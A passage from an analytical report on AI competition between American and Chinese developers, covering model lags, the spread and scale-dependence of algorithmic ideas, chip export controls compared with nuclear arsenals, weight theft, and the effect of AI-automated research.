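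scaling01 tried to forecast this by extending the trends of two Chinese companies. Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview about 8.6 and 8.8 months after its April release, with a range across the two of 6.6 to 12.5 months. This is well above the backward-looking figure of around five months for Kimi K3. The forecast assumes that both companies keep improving at the same rate, which they may not. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

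### From models to ideas

The lag between two developers' models does not measure how long a technique takes to spread from one to the other. The follower may hear about a new technique within days, then spend five months getting chips, preparing data and training. Or it may never learn the technique and reach the same score five months later in some other way, perhaps by distillation.

The lag is also counted only from the day a model goes on sale, and by then the company's staff may have known how to build it for months. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A secret behind either model would have been older than the public lag suggests, and would have had longer to leak.

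A developer whose models are behind can still be ahead on some ideas. On Epoch AI's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released six months earlier, and probably used less than a fiftieth of the training compute. The compute estimates are rough, and distillation may account for part of the difference in compute, but Moonshot probably knew at least as much as xAI about training a model with little compute.

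Better evidence about ideas comes from cases where a company showed a new ability but kept at least part of the method secret, and others then reproduced the ability.

In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins by a huge margin. DeepMind outlined its approach in a talk but did not publish the full method or code until July 2021. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington combined some of those ideas with its own and, in June 2021, about seven months after the contest, presented RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. Baker's group had worked on protein structure for more than twenty years, so this is an especially strong example of what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity.

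The other case is OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, but it hid the model's full chains of reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

How long the rebuilding took depends on what counts as success. R1 outscored the o1 preview on Epoch AI's index a little over four months after the preview's release. By then OpenAI had released the full o1, which was better. The first open-weight model to outscore the full o1 was Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, seven months after o1's release. Cloutier and colleagues count 8.5 months, from the preview to an improved R1 in May 2025.

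The idea must have reached DeepSeek in less time than any of these figures, since the company still had to train the model afterwards. It may not have come from OpenAI at all. Cloutier and colleagues point out that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to think. OpenAI's o1 added proof that the approach worked at scale, much as Hiroshima proved to Soviet leaders that an atomic bomb worked.

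These two cases show that a guarded method can spread within months. They don't establish that most do, because the well-known cases are mostly successes, as with the bomb programmes.

### What developers publish and what they withhold

The leading American companies now publish much less than when Google published the transformer in 2017, which makes the short lags harder to explain. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. Meta, which had released the weights of its Llama models, offered its 2026 model Muse Spark only through a programming interface, according to the table from Epoch AI.

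American companies still release some weights, usually of models well below their best. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 was about 12 points below the Gemini model Google was selling at the time. These releases are useful to customers and researchers, but competitors learn little from them about the methods behind the strongest models.

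Leading Chinese developers mostly release the weights of their best models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all done so, often with a technical report. This let Epoch AI publish an analysis of R1's design and training cost eleven days after DeepSeek released it. Moonshot announced that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. To compare it with American models, scaling01 had to estimate their size, partly from a remark by the head of Cursor, which makes coding software.

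Chinese developers also limit what they release. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described the method but withheld the training data and training code. In January 2025, the AI company Hugging Face started a public project to reconstruct them. Alibaba has released many open-weight models, but it sold some of its strongest, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a service.

So the openness premise is about half right, but the part that is wrong matters more for denial. The leading companies have been fairly secretive since 2023, yet followers have stayed within months of them for most of that time, so publication by the leaders can't be the main reason that lags are short.

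Openness among Chinese developers may matter more. Moonshot built its Kimi K2 models on a design close to the one DeepSeek had published for its V3 model, so it did not have to develop one from scratch. If Chinese developers stopped sharing, whether for profit or because of Beijing's proposed export rules, each would have to repeat more of the others' work. Their lag behind the American frontier might then grow even without any new secrecy in the United States.

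## Experiments on what an algorithm is worth without computing power

Fast-spreading AI techniques undermine chip controls only if a rival can do a lot with them on the chips it already has. Researchers have started to test this by training small models with old and new techniques and measuring how much computing power each technique needs. The most detailed experiment suggests that the field's biggest idea helped developers with plenty of computing power far more than those with little. But the models were tiny, and the ideas a rival might steal today could follow a different pattern.

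### Measuring an idea in compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with an algorithm, A, using an amount of compute, C. A better algorithm, A′, reaches the same performance with less. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f, such that A′ needs only this much compute:

C / f(C)

If f(C) is 3, the new algorithm matches the old one's results with a third of the compute. "Algorithm" here means everything about training except the compute, including the network's design and the balance between model size and the amount of data.

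In the simplest case, f is constant. An idea that triples efficiency in a small model also triples it in a huge one, so anyone can measure the gain with one test that needs little compute. If f changes with C, the improvement is scale-dependent. The same idea might multiply efficiency by 8 in a small model and by several hundred in a large one, and it could reduce efficiency below a certain size.

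Earlier estimates mostly assumed that better algorithms bring the same efficiency gain at every scale of computing. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published language models and concluded that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that gain applied at every scale, the field's ideas would be extremely valuable even to a rival with very few chips.

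### Old parts in a modern model

Gundlach and colleagues first tried to find out what produced the factor of 22,000. They used ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They tested a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, almost 800,000 times smaller than Kimi K3. They replaced its modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text.

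Most components made little difference. A better way of keeping signals stable between layers raised efficiency by 87 per cent, and a better way of encoding word order raised it by 44 per cent. A newer activation function, the rule for how each unit responds to its inputs, added 17 per cent. Changing how training steps shrink over time added less than 5 per cent.

The gains also overlapped. When the researchers reversed four improvements at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate effects had predicted 3.55. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), one of the sequential designs that the Transformer replaced. The combined gain was 7.9-fold, against a predicted 21.7-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a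 Model T. Similarly, a stolen component that is very valuable to its owner may do much less in a rival's older system.

The team used published estimates for improvements that it could not easily test in such small models: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, a factor of 3 for better data, and a factor of 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

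### An advantage that grows with scale

Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the size of the models. They trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs in a similar range. In each family, the loss followed a simple curve:

loss = 1.9 + k × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is never fully predictable. The constant k sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower loss, which took the Transformer roughly 30 times more compute than a loss of 5.3 did, the LSTM needed 29 times as much as the Transformer.

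A Transformer with components from 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer therefore changed how well models scale, while the later refinements the team tested had little effect on scaling.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a frontier training run in 2023. They also included the gain from a 2022 finding by Hoffmann and colleagues, who showed that training data should grow about as fast as model size. Developers had previously followed a rule that put most extra compute into bigger models. Gundlach's team calculated the gain from published formulas instead of running experiments.

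| Change | Gain at the 2023 frontier | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | Yes |
| Other improvements combined | 2.6 | Assumed not |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare each gain's share on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, and the team suggests that better data, untested innovations or errors in its own exponents could explain the difference.

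If this is right, much of the apparently steady stream of new algorithms was one idea becoming more valuable as developers bought more chips. The team estimates that at 10¹⁶ operations, the whole period's progress could have amounted to only about a 20-fold gain. Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, would have delivered a 32-fold gain in ten years.

### Two rivals with the same idea

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has one, and both use an old algorithm. The leader then finds a new algorithm that, at the follower's scale, does as well as the old one would with 10 times the compute. The table below shows how much compute each side would need to match its performance using the old algorithm.

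| Situation | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the idea | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Constant gain, leader only | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Constant gain, both | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Growing gain, leader only | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 |
| Growing gain, both | 6,000 | 10 | 600 |

In the growing case, the leader's gain is 60 instead of 10. On the fitted curves, the gain is proportional to the new algorithm's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so 100 times as much compute multiplies the gain by about 6.

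If the gain is the same at any amount of compute, a follower that steals the idea returns to where it started, at a hundredth of the leader's level. If the gain grows with compute, the follower ends up six times further behind than before the discovery, even with the same idea. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would lose less, as its disadvantage would grow from tenfold to about 24-fold.

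Whether the algorithm's advantage is constant or grows with scale, stealing it still gives the follower a tenfold gain. Once both sides use the new algorithm, the follower needs exactly 100 times more compute to match the leader, again in both cases. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with little compute catch up, accordingly finds that scale-dependent progress does not change its long-run results. An advantage that grows with scale does, however, make the lack of chips a greater handicap. A hundredfold increase in compute removes 27 per cent of the loss above the floor on the LSTM's curve and 35 per cent on the Transformer's.

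### Small models and a long extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an old Nvidia chip. None of the training runs used much more than 10¹⁸ operations, but the 352-fold gain applies to runs about 10,000 times larger. Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, objects to this extrapolation in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), because the relationship between gains and scale might change at larger scales.

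The team tested how much a small error would matter by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860 if the curve still passed through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, and from 17 to 2.16 million in a cruder version of the test. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every version, so that conclusion is more reliable than the figure of 3,360. The penalty of 6 in the example is also uncertain, and would be somewhere between 4 and 9.

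The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to tune large Transformers, while Gundlach's team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Other evidence on the exponents is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also scaled better than LSTMs on speech, whereas Bansal and colleagues found little difference between several designs for translation, including one that combined a Transformer with an LSTM.

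The choice of baseline matters even more for judging what a rival could steal. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary Transformers of the same size, its advantage stays constant at twofold. Every serious AI developer already has the Transformer, so the 352-fold gain is a poor guide to the value of a present-day secret. That value depends on how the leader's current methods compare with the rival's, which nobody outside the companies can test.

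### Newer ideas

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested newer ideas at a larger scale in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. One method starts with a shallow network and adds layers during training. Compared with a standard Transformer, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹, where the model had 7.4 billion weights. The researchers project a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations. On that trend, a rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute would get a gain only about a fifth smaller. This supports the claim that gains can grow with scale, but also suggests that the Transformer was an extreme case of this.

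Mixture-of-experts may be a stronger example. Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one paper that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. In both, the gain kept growing with compute. The estimates differ widely, but if either is right, scale-dependent ideas account for even more of past progress than Gundlach's team calculated.

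Improvements in data, by contrast, could help developers with little computing power most. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. They suspect that careful selection of data matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text, but their experiments were too small to test this. If they are right, a stolen method for filtering data might help a rival with few chips more than it helps its owner.

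Neither they nor Gundlach and colleagues measured post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models represented roughly a tenfold gain. Forethought expects this gain to depend on scale, because training can only reward a model for tasks it sometimes completes, and small models rarely succeed. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the gain at different scales, as Gundlach's team did for pre-training. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, so this is probably the largest gap in the evidence.

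### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of published language models | about 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training at frontier scale, compared with an LSTM | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data in small models | 1.6 |
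| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, mostly reflecting pre-training | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10 (range 2 to 50) |

Even estimates that agree can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that costs halve every six to eight months, and notes that two concern the cost of training and the third the cost of running a model. Ho also accepts a serious criticism of the 2024 estimate, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower.

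The estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* came after the first version of Gundlach's paper, but it does not settle whether algorithmic gains depend on scale. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to work out how capability rises with compute, treats any further improvement over time as algorithmic, and assumes that this gain is the same at every scale. The compute needed for a given capability might fall faster at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²¹, but the paper had too little data to check. A government therefore can't assume from the sixfold rate, which comes from frontier models, that a rival with few chips improves equally fast.

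Some evidence suggests that small-scale progress has been quick. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which they attribute to algorithms. That is about 2.5-fold a year, the same rate they quote from Gundlach's work for frontier models and faster than the 1.5-fold they give for small models. GPT-2 is a single, well-studied target and may be unusual, but the result is a reason not to assume that ideas do little for small developers.

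### Stealing ideas without chips

A thief with few chips can expect a stolen idea to reduce the compute its models need, but probably not to give it frontier models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. The study used a regression to divide each model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning among training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods and everything else. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold and some developers of small models were up to 61 times more efficient than others.

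This study is not fully independent of the experiments, because Thompson also worked on Gundlach's paper. It also attributes to compute some gains that come from ideas, because its regression assumes that extra compute helps every developer equally. If a technique makes extra compute more useful, the benefit is counted as an effect of compute. Some of the efficiency of small models probably comes from distillation, which a rival cannot copy just by learning a method.

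Some secrets have no value without hardware. Patel and Han argue that many design changes mainly helped keep training stable as models and clusters grew, and a developer that never trains at that size does not need those changes. But a developer with fewer chips than the leader can still have a great deal of compute. If the leader trains with 10²⁶ operations, a rival with a hundredth of that is still far above the scale of any of these experiments, and most techniques that work at the frontier would probably help it substantially.

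Forethought concludes that if a government limits the size of training runs, better algorithms will weaken the limit more slowly than the older estimates implied, so there is less need to restrict research as well. It also concludes that suppressing ideas will work badly if training runs keep growing, because large gains become obvious as they do. At today's scale, even a clumsy version of the Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so someone would soon have noticed it.

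This suggests that secrecy is least necessary against a rival country with few chips and least effective against one with many. The argument is convincing for an idea as powerful as the Transformer, but weaker for the many techniques that save 20 or 50 per cent of the compute, since a rival could overlook several of these for years. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* allows that secrecy could considerably slow developers with little compute, although they would still catch up eventually as long as the field shares some of its progress. A government that wants only a few years' delay may care more about slowing a rival than about whether it eventually catches up.

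### Finding ideas without chips

A rival that cannot steal an algorithm may discover it independently, and many such discoveries have needed little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. Half of them could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that many developers were using in 2023 and 2024. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

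But the figure of one half counts innovations without weighting them by value. Gundlach's ablations show that most innovations contribute little and a few contribute a lot. Barnett also found that the compute required for innovations that took significant resources doubled every year. The half that stayed within reach might therefore include few of the most valuable ideas, especially recent ones.

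A small developer can spot a scale-dependent idea only if its advantage begins at a scale the developer can test. The Transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, so a laboratory with a handful of chips could have recognised its advantage. According to Forethought, the better rule for balancing model size and data performs about the same as the old one at 10²⁰ operations and pulls ahead only above that, so a small laboratory would have had no reason to switch. Small tests can also favour ideas that don't scale. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work in small models and then fail in large ones.

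A shortage of chips could also lead researchers to different ideas. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found so many techniques that favour large models because developers kept buying more compute and looked for ways to use it. Developers who expected their compute to stay limited would look for techniques that suit small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. This is speculation, but if it is right, past experiments may understate what a country under long-lasting chip controls could discover.

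A country with few chips could think of the same ideas as a frontier developer, but it could not easily find out which ones work at large scale. A leaked list of what worked and what failed in the developer's large experiments would provide that knowledge, and would become more valuable if the country later obtained the chips to use it. A developer that can protect only some of its knowledge should therefore protect its large-scale test results before ideas that anyone could check on eight chips.

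## Resource accounts: one-time builds and continuing supply

A country that has made enough enriched uranium or plutonium for its arsenal can close the plant and keep the arsenal. An AI developer that stops getting chips keeps its models too, but it falls behind as others build better ones. Chip controls can therefore keep hurting a rival that competes at the frontier, even if it already knows everything the leader knows. This applies much less to a rival that wants AI for one particular purpose.

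### A stock and a relative position

An arsenal is a stock, meaning a quantity that builds up and then persists. Suppose a state has S₀ weapons, makes no more, and loses a fraction d of them to ageing each year. After t years it has:

S₀ × (1 − d)^t

Suppose a state has 100 weapons, needs 50 to deter an attack and loses 2 per cent of its stock each year. It would have about 82 weapons after ten years and 50 after about 34 years. The size of the rival's arsenal does not affect this calculation, because the state's 50 weapons can destroy the same cities even if the rival builds twice as many.

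A frontier developer cares about its position relative to the leader. One rough measure of this is effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year and the follower's by a factor h, the follower's position after t years, as a fraction of the leader's, is:

R₀ × (h/g)^t

The follower's models never get worse, but its position decays whenever h is smaller than g.

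Suppose the two start level, and each year the leader's compute grows fourfold and better algorithms make it 2.5 times as efficient, so g is 10. These numbers are also illustrative, but Epoch AI reports fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's compute spending, and 2.5 is within the range of published estimates of algorithmic progress.

| What the follower gets from now on | h | Position after two years (leader = 1) | Lag after two years |
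|---|---|---|---|
| More chips and new ideas | 10 | 1 | none |
| More chips, no new ideas | 4 | 0.16 | 10 months |
| New ideas, no more chips | 2.5 | 0.06 | 14 months |
| Neither | 1 | 0.01 | 24 months |

Losing new chips delays the follower more than losing new ideas here, but only because compute grows faster than algorithms improve. With Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain from algorithms, the order reverses, and the lag is 15 months without new ideas and 9 months without new chips. In the model, an idea also yields the same gain at any scale, so the model understates the delay from a chip shortage if gains grow with scale.

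In the third row, the follower keeps the chips it had at the start. Chips work for years, so they are a stock too, and an export ban stops a rival from adding compute but doesn't shut down what it already has. The owner of rented chips can cut off access at once, so a foreign developer that rents from companies under American control is much more exposed than one with its own data centres. Epoch AI notes that even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

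A country could also move chips from other uses to its best developers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If the same is true within a country under chip controls, its government could more than double its best developers' compute without importing anything, though it could do this only once.

The estimate also bears on how fast a follower falls behind. Epoch AI argues that frontier developers can keep up their present growth for long only if the whole industry builds data centres even faster than it does now, when yearly investment is already approaching $1 trillion. Hardware denial is most powerful while the leaders are growing fast. If the leader's compute only doubled each year, a follower with new ideas but no more chips would have a quarter of the leader's effective compute after two years instead of a sixteenth.

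### Where the compute goes

Final training runs took a minority of the research budget at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. If one final run had needed most of the compute, a rival could have saved up chips for it and then managed with few. Denain and Wu measured spending in dollars, and they point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the experiments' share of the calculations performed is somewhat smaller than their share of spending.

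Serving users takes a large but varying share of a developer's compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving around a billion users. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. On these figures, a developer could keep selling its present model with half its chips or fewer, but it needs the rest to produce the next one.

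Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Josh You, 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Some of that went on compute rented at short notice, which the company says costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic could have waited for cheaper chips, so paying the premium is good evidence that it thought delay would cost it more.

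Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion over roughly the next two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These are weaker evidence of need because they reflect what the company expects to use, and companies in a boom sometimes order too much.

Serving users also brings in money for more chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio fell because revenue grew faster than compute costs, which quadrupled in the year to that second quarter. Revenue from a successful model can fund the next one, whereas an arsenal earns nothing. A developer that cannot get enough chips to serve its customers therefore has less money to spend on its next model, unless its government makes up the difference.

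Better efficiency has not reduced the need for compute so far. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of compute is falling steeply but usage is rising faster, so total spending keeps climbing. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Because the finding draws on chip sales, the difference suggests that newer chips are better at running agents than their raw speed implies. If so, a rival limited to older chips is further behind in running agents than its raw computing capacity would indicate.

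### Ten times less compute

Leading AI companies spend far more on compute than their followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

In the model above, a follower whose compute grows as fast as the leader's stays the same distance behind. Epoch AI offers this as one reason Chinese models have not fallen much further behind American ones, since the compute gap between the two countries does not seem to have changed much. It calls this reading debatable because it has estimates of the compute used for individual models but few estimates of total compute budgets.

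It also argues that followers are unlikely to make up a tenfold difference by copying methods. Even if a follower understood a new model's methods the day it was released, the follower's own training run might take three months, and the leader would move further ahead in that time. The leader can also copy the follower, especially if the follower publishes. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they learn from the leaders has not removed their need to experiment.

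With the illustrative numbers, a tenfold gap in effective compute amounts to a lag of one year. The measured lags are shorter, at three to ten months, as one would expect if followers distil from the leaders' models or prepare heavily for public tests. These lags also mean that a company with a tenth of the compute need not be hopelessly behind. A government that uses chip controls to gain time should expect to gain months, at least while the rival's own supply keeps growing.

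### Arsenals decay too

Nuclear forces fit the category of one-time builds less neatly than the model implies. Many modern warheads contain tritium, a form of hydrogen, and their owners have to keep replacing it because half of it decays in about 12 years. Missiles and submarines also wear out. The United States spends tens of billions of dollars a year operating and replacing its nuclear forces, comparable to Anthropic's annual rate of compute spending in late 2026. Upkeep is modest only when compared with the cost of building such forces from nothing, or when a state has a small, simple arsenal.

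Skill also has to be maintained, though according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, a state could stop designing weapons for about two generations before it lost the ability to replace them.

A nuclear state also cannot completely ignore its rivals' progress. More accurate missiles, better missile defences or new ways of finding submarines could leave it with too few weapons that would survive an attack and reach their targets. An arsenal's advantage therefore decays as an AI model's does, but over decades rather than months. A supply control that took 30 years to affect a nuclear state would be of little use in a crisis, whereas a chip control could have a noticeable effect within a year or two.

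### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a finished product that needs no experiments or training and works as well from the first day as it does for its owner. Stealing weights is the closest thing in AI to stealing a bomb, except that the thief can make more copies and the owner still has the original.

Weights are easier to guard than insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, while insights are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

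A thief needs chips to run stolen weights, but far fewer than a frontier developer has. The leading closed developers do not publish the size of their models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, gives some idea. At one byte per weight, it would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equal to about 1.7 million H100s. Chip controls could therefore keep a thief from serving a billion users or running huge numbers of agents, but they would not stop the thief from using the model on a smaller scale.

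A stolen model's advantage shrinks as other models improve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares the four-month lag of open-weight models to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A thief might keep an advantage for longer than four months. OpenAI's o3 led all Chinese models for nine months, so a Chinese thief who took it on its release date would have had a better model than any domestic one throughout that period.

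The theft could be worth more than this if the thief trained the stolen model further, which takes much less compute than starting again, or stole each new model as it appeared. Repeated theft would become a continuing supply, keeping the thief near the frontier without any large experiments of its own. A company that discovers a theft should therefore worry more about whether the thief can steal again than about the model it has lost.

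### One dangerous use

A government or criminal group may want AI for one purpose without wanting to lead the field. If a certain level of ability is enough for that purpose, the group needs to reach it only once. Like Kemp's centrifuge builders, it faces a fixed standard, and later progress at the frontier does not take that ability away.

Such a standard also takes less compute to reach over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the compute a leader once used could match the leader's old result a little over two years later, without getting any more chips. The true rate may be slower, and the calculation assumes that the group learns the better algorithms. A group with a fixed supply of chips can get closer to the goal only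 through new ideas, so keeping those ideas secret could matter more here than in the contest at the frontier.

Often the group would not need to train a model, because open models that run on a personal computer are only slightly behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI. Neither chip controls nor secrecy would stop someone from downloading one.

The danger of some uses depends on the opponent's capabilities, though. A model that finds software flaws is most useful while the flaws are unknown, and defenders with newer models can find and repair them first. Its value to an attacker falls as defenders improve, much as a developer falls further behind when the leader improves. A model that gives correct instructions for making a poison stays just as dangerous unless someone improves the defences against that poison. Chip controls are much better suited to countering the first kind of use, because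 they can help defenders stay ahead.

### When AI does the research

So far, compute and ideas have been separate inputs. They become linked if AI systems do a substantial part of AI research, because a developer can then use chips to run more AI researchers.

Suppose, in the earlier model, that AI researchers raise the leader's yearly gain from algorithms from 2.5-fold to fivefold, while a follower with fewer chips stays at 2.5-fold. Even if both sides' compute still grows fourfold, the follower's position relative to the leader halves every year. Epoch AI also argues, without giving numbers, that the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stayed fixed. In April 2026 it described the effect so far as perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years.

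The evidence since then conflicts. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not significantly sped up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

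The forecasting group AI Futures Project reached a very different view in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports a unanimous judgement that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. DeepMind could observe its own work directly, whereas the forecasters were estimating from outside. But DeepMind's result describes one company up to October, and laboratories may differ in how well they use AI and how many chips they can spare for it.

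Anthropic's share prospectus gives some support to the forecasters. In its November amendment, the company warns that it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the first version, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A company selling shares benefits from this impression, but investors can sue it if the prospectus misleads them. The warning is about what may happen soon, so it is compatible with DeepMind's finding that little had happened yet.

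*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found in August that the public record of algorithmic optimisation did not yet show an appreciable acceleration. The paper calls this something of a puzzle, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January that a simple model, with trivial spending on compute, beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. One possible explanation is that the largest gains are unpublished. AI companies have often announced that their tools found ways to make their own systems more efficient, and they have strong reasons to keep the details private.

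Compute could also be the bottleneck. AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still needs compute to run, and experiments already take most of the research compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied. That would explain how DeepMind could automate most of its coding without speeding up its progress. Automated researchers would then help the side with more chips in two ways, since that side could run more of them and test more of their ideas.

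But AI researchers could help followers as well. In a few months, a developer that far behind the frontier will have AI researchers about as good as the leader's are now, and it can use them to reconstruct what the leader has already shown to be possible. That takes fewer failed experiments than the original discovery. If the leader's new ideas leak as fast as they do now, the follower's algorithms will improve faster too, and much of the leader's extra gain will disappear. AI that does research therefore makes guarding ideas more worthwhile, because more of what a large supply of chips produces will be ideas that a rival can copy.

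## Expert judgement and case reports on leaks from AI companies

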